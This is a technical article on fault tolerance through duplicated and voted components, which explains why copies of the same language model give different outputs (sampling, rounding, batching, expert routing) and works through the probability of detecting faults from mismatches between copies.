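# Fault tolerance from duplicated neural networks whose outputs vary

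## How duplication detects and masks faults

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct service while part of it is faulty. Engineers often achieve it by duplication, which means running several copies of a component on the same input, comparing their outputs and acting on the output that the copies agree on. Railway signalling and spacecraft electronics both use this method. It is also an obvious candidate for neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned in training, because they now classify images, detect obstacles for vehicles and write text. However, the method assumes that healthy copies produce the same output from the same input, and healthy copies of many neural networks can produce different ones.

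A fault is a defect or disturbance in hardware, software, weights or configuration that can make an output wrong. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues point out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that a fault may have no effect, because the system may never need the corrupted value or may overwrite it first. Duplication deals with the faults that do reach an output. It is most useful against silent data corruption, a wrong computed value that triggers no hardware or software error signal. Unlike a crash, such an error goes unnoticed unless there is a second value to compare it with.

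### Comparators and voters

The simplest arrangement has two copies and a comparator, a circuit or program that checks whether the two outputs are identical and raises an error flag if they are not. If two copies of a train controller compute braking distances of 412 and 908 metres, the mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which copy is wrong, so the pair cannot supply the correct figure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an encryption circuit of this kind, which holds its previous value after a mismatch until the two copies agree again. This stops the corrupted value from spreading, but any repair has to come from outside the pair, for instance from a reset or a supervisory controller.

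With a third copy, the system can still produce the correct output when one copy is faulty, which engineers call masking. If two controllers give 412 and one gives 908, a majority voter passes on 412, and the train brakes correctly. The voting logic is simple. For three single bits A, B and C, the University of Pisa lecture slides *Redundancy in fault tolerant computing* give it as "A and B, or B and C, or A and C". The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analyzed how it could improve the reliability of an entire computer.

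Agreement between copies does not prove that their output is correct. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, when three copies agree, it is much more likely that all three are right than that all three have failed in the same way, and when one copy differs from the other two, it is probably the faulty one. But two copies that fail identically will outvote the working one. If outputs are longer than a single bit, three copies can also give three different answers. The voter then has no majority to pass on, so the system, like a pair of copies that disagree, has detected a problem but cannot supply a correct output.

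A design can detect a fault without delivering the right output, and vice versa. Detection can also fail, either by reporting a fault when all copies are healthy (a false alarm) or by reporting none when a copy is faulty (a miss).

### The arithmetic of voting

Two-out-of-three is one case of k-out-of-n voting, in which a system accepts an output only if at least k of its n copies give it. Let R be the probability that one copy works. If all copies have the same R and fail independently of one another, the number of working copies follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that at least k of them work is

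P = Σ C(n, j) Rʲ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. Course slides from James Madison University give this as an important special case and warn that the general calculation, without independence and equal probabilities, is very complicated.

For two-out-of-three, the sum has two terms, 3R²(1 − R) for exactly two working copies and R³ for all three, and equals 3R² − 2R³. If each copy fails with a probability of 1%, R is 0.99 and the terms are 0.029403 and 0.970299. They add up to 0.999702, so the system fails with a probability of about 0.03%, roughly 1/34 of the failure probability of a single copy.

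Voting among three copies improves reliability only when each copy's reliability, R, is above 0.5. At 0.5 the trio is as reliable as one copy, and below that it is worse. A computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure has a 37% chance of doing so, and by the formula, three such computers with one voter at the end have about a 31% chance. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore proposed dividing the computer into 60 modules, each far more reliable than the whole, triplicating every module and voting between modules. With perfect voters, this raises the reliability to 95%.

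### Stopping safely or carrying on

The formula gives how often enough copies work. It does not separate systems that stop from systems that deliver a wrong output, a difference that matters more in many applications. In *Deterministic Parallel Programming for Railway Applications*, Medina Duarte and Tummeltshammer describe a signalling platform from Thales that offers both two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three operation. Trains, unlike aircraft, can often stop safely. An axle counter, which monitors whether a stretch of track is free, can respond to a detected fault by reporting the track as occupied. This closes the line but puts nobody in danger, because no train enters.

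With the same 1% failure probability per copy, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Enough healthy copies to deliver the right output | One faulty copy stops the system | Enough faulty copies for a wrong output to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, no comparison | 99% | never | 1% |
| Two-out-of-two | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 99.97% | never (the voter masks the fault) | 0.03% |

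The last column gives upper bounds for the voted systems, because two faulty copies would also have to produce the same wrong output. Two-out-of-two delivers the right output less often than a single copy does, but it cuts the risk of an undetected wrong output by a factor of at least a hundred. Two-out-of-three protects slightly less against that risk but almost never stops. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, writing about the same Thales platform, treat the two configurations as equally safe and regard availability as the reason to add a third copy. The design is still current. Europe's Rail's *D36.4* (2026) reports a train-control application from another supplier running on the platform in a two-out-of-three configuration, in a simulator.

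A system can compromise between stopping and carrying on. Durmuş et al. discuss a voting scheme for railway interlocking (the equipment that sets signals and points). When the copies differ on some bits of a decision, the scheme sets only those bits to their safe values and keeps the rest.

In 2011 Wagner, Apollonio and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared designs for the loops that shut down a large particle-physics machine in an emergency (*Architecture for Interlock Systems*). Using their default failure rates and a 30-day run, they calculated that a design in which either of two lines can trigger the shutdown would miss a real emergency with a probability of about 1.5 in a million, compared with 4.6 in a million for two-out-of-three and about 400 in a million for a single line. It also had a 41% chance of stopping the machine unnecessarily, compared with 14% for two-out-of-three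 and 23% for a single line. They call the either-line design one-out-of-two because they count the lines needed to stop the machine. The railway engineers count the copies needed to keep a system running, so they would call the same design two-out-of-two. In an interlock loop, two-out-of-two means that both lines must trigger before the machine stops.

### Which faults duplication was designed for

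Faults differ in how long they last and in how many copies they affect. A transient fault occurs once and leaves no lasting defect, as when radiation flips a bit in a register. A persistent fault, such as a damaged chip, stays until somebody repairs it. A shared fault is present in every copy. A compiler bug is persistent, and it is also shared if every copy runs the program the compiler produced.

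Engineers designed duplication for physical faults that hit one copy at a time. Von Neumann had analysed transient failures caused by noise. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed permanent failures and noted that the same techniques work against both. A cheaper variant runs the computation twice on one machine and compares the results, but it protects only against transient faults, because a damaged chip can give the same wrong answer both times.

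If a voter masks a persistent fault in one of three copies without reporting it, the system is left running on the other two and cannot mask another fault. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical systems combine it with detection and repair. The Thales platform isolates a faulty copy and continuously tests its hardware in the background, and the recent trial by Europe's Rail included restarting failed copies and returning them to the group.

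Identical copies are of little use against a fault they share. If all of them give the same wrong output, the comparator detects no difference and the voter passes the error on. The standard example is the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one of them on standby, to measure its attitude and motion. The two had identical hardware and software. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that both failed at the same time. The rocket veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. ESA reported that the inquiry board traced the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software. A third identical unit would have contained the same errors.

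According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies suit physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, while design faults that recur reliably under the same conditions call for separately designed versions. For an elusive bug that depends on a rare combination of timing and load, going back and trying again may be enough. In a neural network, the counterpart of the recurring design fault is an error learned in training, which every copy with the same weights contains.

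### Three assumptions

The figure of 0.03% is based on the assumptions that healthy copies agree, copies fail independently, and the voter works. Engineers have to design conventional systems to meet each of these assumptions.

Railway engineers call agreement among healthy copies replica determinism, and Gerstinger and colleagues describe it as a prerequisite for voting. According to Medina Duarte and Tummeltshammer, the Thales platform enforces it by forbidding applications to call the random number function rand(), read the local clock or create new threads while running, and by delivering the same messages to all copies in the same order. Some healthy hardware can still disagree. The Pisa slides mention analogue-to-digital converters, whose outputs can differ in the last bit when they measure the same signal, causing a mismatch in a bit-by-bit vote.

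The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently, and even small departures from independence can raise the failure rate substantially. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, and one in ten of those failures hits all three copies at once. The shared failures alone then contribute 0.1%, and the system fails with a probability of about 0.12%, four times what it would be if the failures were independent. Better voting cannot reduce the shared failures, because the copies agree. Writing several versions of the program helps, though according to the Pisa slides even separately developed versions have faults in common.

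The third assumption concerns the voter or comparator, the only part that the simple design does not duplicate. A voter with a 0.1% chance of failing would be over three times as likely to bring the system down as the three copies it votes on. A faulty comparator can raise false alarms or miss every later fault. Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well, one for each copy of the next module, so that a single voter failure corrupts the input to only one copy. They found that with voters that work with probability 0.999, their example computer reaches its highest reliability, 98.8%, at 1,000 modules, where voting circuitry makes up half of the equipment. Beyond that point, the additional voters' failures outweigh their benefit. To reach 95% reliability, the computer needs 67 modules, compared with 60 if the voters were perfect, and 3.2 times the hardware of the original machine.

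### Identical AI components

Guidance on building AI systems has adopted duplication with little change. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) took redundancy from reliability practice and proposed it for AI components under the name "homogeneous redundancy", and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the same pattern. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes it most fully. Developers deploy several identical AI components, such as two brake controllers, cross-check their outputs and accept a result only if there is a consensus. A user or operator can review any result that fails the check. CSIRO lists Tesla's driving computer and Waymo's vehicles among the known uses. CSIRO says Tesla's computer acts on the consensus of two AI chips, but the Waymo examples are redundant brakes, steering and motion sensors, not copies of a network.

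CSIRO gives two reasons for the pattern, and the first is stronger. Hardware may produce malicious data, and if this affects only one copy, comparing the copies is the right way to detect it. The second reason is that an AI component may decide badly when it meets data that were unknown when its developers assembled the training set. Copies with the same weights share this fault, so they will tend to misread an unfamiliar scene in the same way, and the consensus check will accept the result. The *Catalogue* likens the pattern to N-version programming, but that technique relies on independently written programs because identical ones repeat each other's errors. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) has separate guidelines for monitoring discrepancies between redundant AI components and for seeking consensus among models that differ in architecture,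 training data or optimisation.

CSIRO names two drawbacks, the cost of running several components and the time they take to reach a consensus. It does not mention healthy variation, which is the difference between the outputs of fault-free copies given the same input. A language model that uses random numbers to choose its words does what the railway platform forbids. Two healthy copies can set off the comparator, and three can give three acceptable answers with no majority, even if the copies fail independently and the voter is reliable. How well can duplication still detect and mask faults when healthy copies disagree?

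## Why copies of one network give different outputs

Two healthy copies of a network, unlike separately trained versions, have the same weights. If they also receive the same input, any difference between their outputs must come from the way they run. Developers build random numbers into language models to vary the text, which can make the copies' outputs differ. Even without those numbers, the outputs can still differ because computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on what else a server is doing.

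### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ... into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. The temperature, T, controls how predictable the draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2.

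If two copies draw their outputs independently, the probability that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible outputs. In the example, they agree 76% of the time at temperature 0.5, 47% at temperature 1 and 32% at temperature 2. At temperature 1, a comparator would raise a false alarm on more than half of these decisions.

According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most inference engines, the programs that run language models on servers, draw tokens using the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate token, the engine generates a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it to gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), which follows a lopsided bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds T·gᵢ to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest total. Suppose the random numbers for the four support actions are 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The noise terms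 are then −0.19, 2.25, 0.37 and 0.67, and at temperature 1 the totals are 2.31, 3.60, 1.37 and −0.33. The second total is the largest, so the system escalates the case, even though looking up the order was three times as likely.

The method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. *FlashSampling* (2026) traces this result to Gumbel's work of 1954, and *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) proves it. At temperature 1, token j's total is below m with probability exp(−exp(ℓⱼ − m)). Multiplying these probabilities for every token except i by the probability density of token i's total at m gives exp(ℓᵢ − m) · exp(−Z·exp(−m)), where Z is the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all tokens. Integrating over all m gives the probability that token i has the largest total, exp(ℓᵢ)/Z, which is its softmax probability. At any other temperature T, dividing every total by T reduces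 the problem to this case without changing which total is largest.

The trick keeps the randomness separate from the network by taking its noise from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Copies with a shared seed add the same noise, and if their logits are also identical, they choose the same token. They must also use the same sampling method, because different methods will often pick different tokens even with the same seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a common alternative to the trick, which lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains a single random number.

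How much copies vary without a shared seed depends heavily on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question of a multiple-choice test ten times and counted how many questions got the same answer at least nine times. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the share was 79% at temperature 0.3, 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. Three models of 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96% to 99% at temperature 0.3. This variation barely shows in overall accuracy. At temperature 0.3, the small Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points over the ten runs, even though about a fifth of the questions did not get the same answer nine times. The answers were single letters, and free text can vary far more.

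### Temperature zero

Developers who want repeatable output usually set the temperature to zero. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so engines instead take the token with the highest logit. This method, called greedy decoding, uses no random numbers, so many developers assume that a model at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which are both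 correct because Queens is part of New York City.

Since no completion made up more than 7.8% of the runs, two runs picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time. An exact comparator would therefore have raised a false alarm on at least 92% of pairs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) confirms that the output of SGLang, another widely used engine, also varies at temperature zero.

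### Rounding and the order of addition

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. So (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ even when the machine rounds every step correctly.

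Real computers keep more digits, but their results can also depend on the order of addition. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company also summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. A neural network consists largely of long sums of products, so the order can matter in many places.

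The number format determines how large the differences are. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of a number's significant digits, compared with 10 in FP16, also a 16-bit format, and 23 in the 32-bit FP32. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how much the gap between a small model's two highest logits changed when the model processed the same text together with other texts instead of alone. The smallest change was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in FP16 and 0.000001 in FP32. These changes differ by factors of 8 (2³) and 8,192 (2¹³), as expected from the 3-bit and 13-bit differences in the significant digits the formats store.

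Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, examined how this affects a model's answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip (GPU), two or four chips, and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. The texts varied much more than the scores. On the larger set, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of the competition answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16.

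### Other users' requests

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding makes its output vary only if something changes the order.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to thread scheduling. A GPU runs many threads in parallel, and if it added their results as they came in, the order of addition would depend on which thread finished first. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models, because the calculations that produce their output normally don't add results in order of arrival. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's control runs support this view. In every valid experiment, they processed the same text alone twice, and the highest-scoring token never changed.

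According to Thinking Machines, the main cause is batching, in which a server saves time by processing several users' requests together. The kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. With many requests, each processing core can do a whole sum by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a long sum among several cores and add the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their traffic can change the last digits of a user's logits, even though no information passes between the requests. CPUs have the same problem.

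Caching can also change the order in which numbers are added. Engines store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and LMSYS names this cache, along with batching, as a cause of variation. A copy that has the start of a prompt in its cache may divide the remaining sums differently from a copy that computes the whole prompt.

Batch size affects a network's output under some conditions but not others. In one experiment with a half-billion-parameter model in FP16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that raising the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. In a comparison of formats on one chip, the same increase changed the top token at 320 steps in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest logits at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 did not change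 it at any step. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect, so an engineer who tested two copies only at that length would wrongly conclude that they always agree.

Researchers disagree on whether larger batches increase the variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. The three groups used different models, chips and measures. Since each kernel has its own rules for splitting sums, there may be no general trend, and keeping batches small is not a dependable remedy.

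### When a rounding difference changes the token

A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't change the chosen token. Under greedy decoding, it does so only when the two leading candidates are close enough for it to reverse their order. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 experiment, all 62 changes occurred at steps where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of steps were that close. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie from a reasoning model in BF16. In one set-up, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

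Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts, on four models and four types of chip, and compared the probabilities for as long as all runs had produced the same text. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, but those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially (the abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9). The variation was similar across models.

The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, one of 20% or 80% by 1.6, one of 10% or 90% by 0.9, and one of 99% by 0.1. The sensitivity falls gradually as p approaches 0 or 1, so it makes little difference whether the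 cutoff is 20% or 10%.

Fu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Over the 50 runs, about 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. These figures understate how common the variation is, because most of the recorded probabilities are near zero, where little can change.

Copies that share a seed and run at a temperature above zero can disagree when the totals for two candidates are nearly tied after the engine has added the noise. The noise can bring a weaker candidate level with the favourite, so these copies can disagree at steps where greedy copies would not. In the support example, a random number of about 0.68 instead of 0.9 for escalating the case would have put it almost level with looking up the order. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second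 system repeated the calculation with the same seed and the same preceding text. Where the tokens differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

### Expert routing, chips and sensors

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, the other requests in the batch may determine where a token goes. A rounding difference can also change which of two experts with nearly equal scores the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the logits by far more than a last digit. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts. Yet all 1,000 completions were identical when Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with ones whose order of addition does not depend on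 the batch, so limits on the experts' capacity cannot have contributed to the differences seen with the original kernels.

Copies running on different hardware or software can give different outputs even if each processes one request at a time. Karvonen and colleagues list the GPU's architecture, the version of Nvidia's CUDA software and the choice of kernels among the causes. For one mixture-of-experts model, the harmless differences between Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips made a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect. Fu and colleagues found that results varied from run to run by almost the same amount on each of their four chips, but two chips can vary equally and still give different results from each other. Splitting a model over more chips adds another source of variation, and Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

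Copies that read the outside world separately may receive different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal list clocks, live databases and web pages among the things that can change between two runs of an AI system. Suppose two copies of an obstacle detector take pictures 10 milliseconds apart in a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The car moves 20 centimetres between the pictures. If the detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds 50%, one copy may compute 51% and the other 49%, so only the first reports the pedestrian. This is not strictly healthy variation, because the inputs differ, but a comparator that receives only the outputs cannot distinguish it from healthy variation. Delivering one picture to both copies, as the railway platform from Thales does with its messages, removes this cause.

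### How a small difference grows

A language model computes each token from the preceding text, including the tokens it has already generated. Once two copies generate different tokens, they are continuing different texts. Their outputs may soon return to the same content in different words, or they may diverge permanently. A reasoning model can follow different steps and reach a different answer. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support system, one different token can make the system escalate a case instead of looking up the order, after which it works with different information.

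The chance that two copies produce identical text therefore falls quickly with length. If each token matches with probability q when all earlier tokens have matched, then L tokens all match with probability qᴸ. With q = 0.98, two copies produce the same 300 tokens only about 0.2% of the time, and the first mismatch comes on average at the 50th token. The table applies the same formula to the rates at which batching changed the top token in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small model.

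| Chance that a token matches | Same 10 tokens | Same 300 tokens | Same 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 0.2% | about 2 in a billion |
| 99.02% (BF16, 320 changes in 32,640 steps) | 91% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 99.81% (FP16, 62 changes in 32,640 steps) | 98% | 57% | 15% |

Mismatches are not independent, because they occur at near-ties and some texts contain more near-ties than others. In the Feynman test, at most 7.8% of pairs still matched after 1,000 tokens. The formula, which assumes independence, would need a match rate of no more than about 99.75% per token to produce that result. At that rate, at least 23% of pairs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. Some prompts will repeatedly give identical long answers, while others will give answers that diverge within a sentence. Divergence is common even in short tasks. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that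 53.8% of a small model's answers to school-level arithmetic problems contained at least one different token when they changed the batch size from 1 to 32.

### Networks that barely vary

An image classifier with fixed weights may show none of this variation. It computes a score for each label and reports the label with the highest score, without sampling. It does not feed its output back into its input, so a rounding difference cannot grow over successive steps and can change the label only if the top two scores are nearly tied. If every copy runs the same software on the same type of chip and processes one image at a time, the order of addition is normally fixed. The outputs should then be identical to the last bit, and an ordinary comparator can check them.

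Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, according to Thinking Machines, so each network has to be tested to see whether its copies give the same output. Changing the chip, software or batch size can also bring the differences back. An object detector has more chances of a near-tie than a classifier, because it compares many candidate objects with a threshold in every picture. A language model that answers in 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances, and each token it chooses affects all the text that follows.

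## What a single disagreement reveals about a fault

When the outputs of healthy copies vary, a mismatch can come from a fault or from healthy variation. How strongly it suggests a fault depends on how often faults and healthy variation each cause mismatches.

### How often two copies disagree

Suppose a customer-support system has three possible actions. For one message, a healthy copy draws its action from a distribution P, with a 70% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case and a 10% chance of asking for clarification. A faulty copy draws from a distribution Q, where the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. Setting the healthy copy's temperature to 2 instead of 1 would give nearly the same probabilities as Q (52%, 28% and 20%).

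If the copies draw independently, a healthy copy and a faulty one both choose action i with probability pᵢqᵢ. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, call the sum of these products the collision probability. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that the copies disagree:

Two healthy copies: 1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 46%

A healthy and a faulty copy: 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ = 1 − (0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 57%

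The fault adds 11 percentage points to a disagreement rate that is already 46%.

### From a mismatch to the probability of a fault

Because faults are rare, a mismatch is even weaker evidence of one. Suppose one pair in 10,000 contains a faulty copy. In a million pairs, 100 contain a fault, and 57 of those disagree. About 459,954 of the 999,900 healthy pairs also disagree. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.24 in 10,000, and an operator who investigated every mismatch would find about one faulty copy per 8,070 investigations.

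Multiplying the odds of a fault by the ratio of the two disagreement rates, 0.57/0.46 = 1.24, gives the same result. A more serious fault does not raise this ratio much. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at the AI company Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went undetected for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If a similar bug stopped the support system from ever looking up an order but left the relative proportions of the other two actions unchanged, Q would be 0%, 67% and 33%. The faulty copy would then disagree with a healthy one 83% of the time, but one mismatch would still raise the probability of a fault to only 1.8 in 10,000.

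Even a faulty copy that always disagreed with a healthy one could not push the ratio above 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The limit is lower for long texts. In the Feynman test, at least 92% of healthy pairs differed, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of a fault by less than 1.1. One mismatch makes a fault more likely than not only if healthy copies disagree less often than faults occur, which here means less than about once in 10,000 comparisons.

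### Faults that make copies agree more often

Suppose the operator sets one copy's temperature to zero by mistake. The faulty copy always looks up the order, so Q is 100%, 0% and 0%. It disagrees with a healthy copy only when the healthy copy does something else, which happens 30% of the time. The fault reduces the disagreement rate from 46% to 30%. A mismatch is therefore evidence that both copies are healthy, and it lowers the probability of a fault to 0.65 in 10,000.

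The sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is the average probability that a healthy copy would give the faulty copy's answer. A fault that favours common answers raises this average, and one that favours rare answers lowers it. So an engineer who does not know which kind of fault to expect cannot tell whether a mismatch should raise or lower suspicion.

Some faults don't change the disagreement rate. Suppose a fault turns five out of six escalations into requests for clarification and the sixth into a look-up. Q is then 73.3% look-ups, 0% escalations and 26.7% requests for clarification. The faulty copy still disagrees with a healthy one 46% of the time, the same rate as between two healthy copies, so no number of such comparisons would reveal the fault.

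Batu and colleagues use a measure without this blind spot, though it requires each copy to answer the same input more than once. The measure is the sum of the rates at which each copy agrees with itself, minus twice the rate at which the two copies agree with each other. This equals the sum of the squared differences between P and Q, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the copy that always looks up the order, it is 0.54 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.14. For the copy that never escalates, it is about 0.07. The measure becomes weak when there are many possible answers. If two copies each choose evenly among 1,000 texts and have no text in common, it is only 0.002.

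### The limit for any test on one output

An engineer who knew both P and Q would not need the second copy and could raise an alarm whenever the suspect copy chose certain actions. The table gives the error rates of several such rules for the first faulty copy, whose probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Raise an alarm when the copy | False alarm | Miss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| does anything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
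| asks for clarification | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| escalates or asks for clarification | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| looks up the order | 70% | 50% | 120% |
| disagrees with an independent healthy copy | 46% | 43% | 89% |

No rule can bring the sum below 80%. If a rule raises an alarm for a set of answers R, its false-alarm probability is P(R) and its miss probability is 1 − Q(R). They add up to 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)]. The largest value the bracket can take is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is also half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

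TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

So for any test on one output,

false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q) = 0.8.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this and shows that the best rule is to raise an alarm for every answer that is at least as likely under Q as under P. In the example, these answers are escalation and clarification.

The bound also applies to the comparator in the last row, because an independent healthy copy's answer contains no information about whether the other copy is faulty. Comparing the two answers is equivalent to raising an alarm at random with a probability that depends on what the suspect copy does, which is 30% if it looks up the order, 80% if it escalates and 90% if it asks for clarification. This rule is worse than one based on P and Q, but an engineer can use it without knowing either distribution.

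In practice an operator wants few false alarms, which makes faults harder to detect than the bound suggests. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, the bound allows a miss probability as low as 79%, but the best possible test, which raises an alarm on one in ten requests for clarification, misses 98% of a faulty copy's outputs. Kim (2026), in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, points out that the total variation argument limits only the sum of the two error probabilities, and derives bounds that treat them separately. In this example, Kim's bounds give a miss probability of at least 92%.

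### How many comparisons are enough

Repeating the comparison can separate the two disagreement rates. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of comparisons needed to tell a rate p₀ from a higher rate p₁:

N = [(z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the engineer will accept. For 1% false alarms and 90% detection, they are 2.326 and 1.282. With p₀ = 0.46 and p₁ = 0.57, N is about 266, or 275 with a correction for approximating whole-number counts by a smooth curve. In 266 comparisons, two healthy copies disagree about 122 times on average, and a pair that includes the faulty copy disagrees about 152 times. The test raises an alarm when there are more than 141 disagreements.

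A test that used the chosen actions themselves would need fewer outputs, but still far more than one. Two outputs lower the minimum sum of the two errors only from 0.80 to 0.76. The total variation distance becomes harder to compute as the number of outputs grows, but *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it that is accurate up to constant factors.

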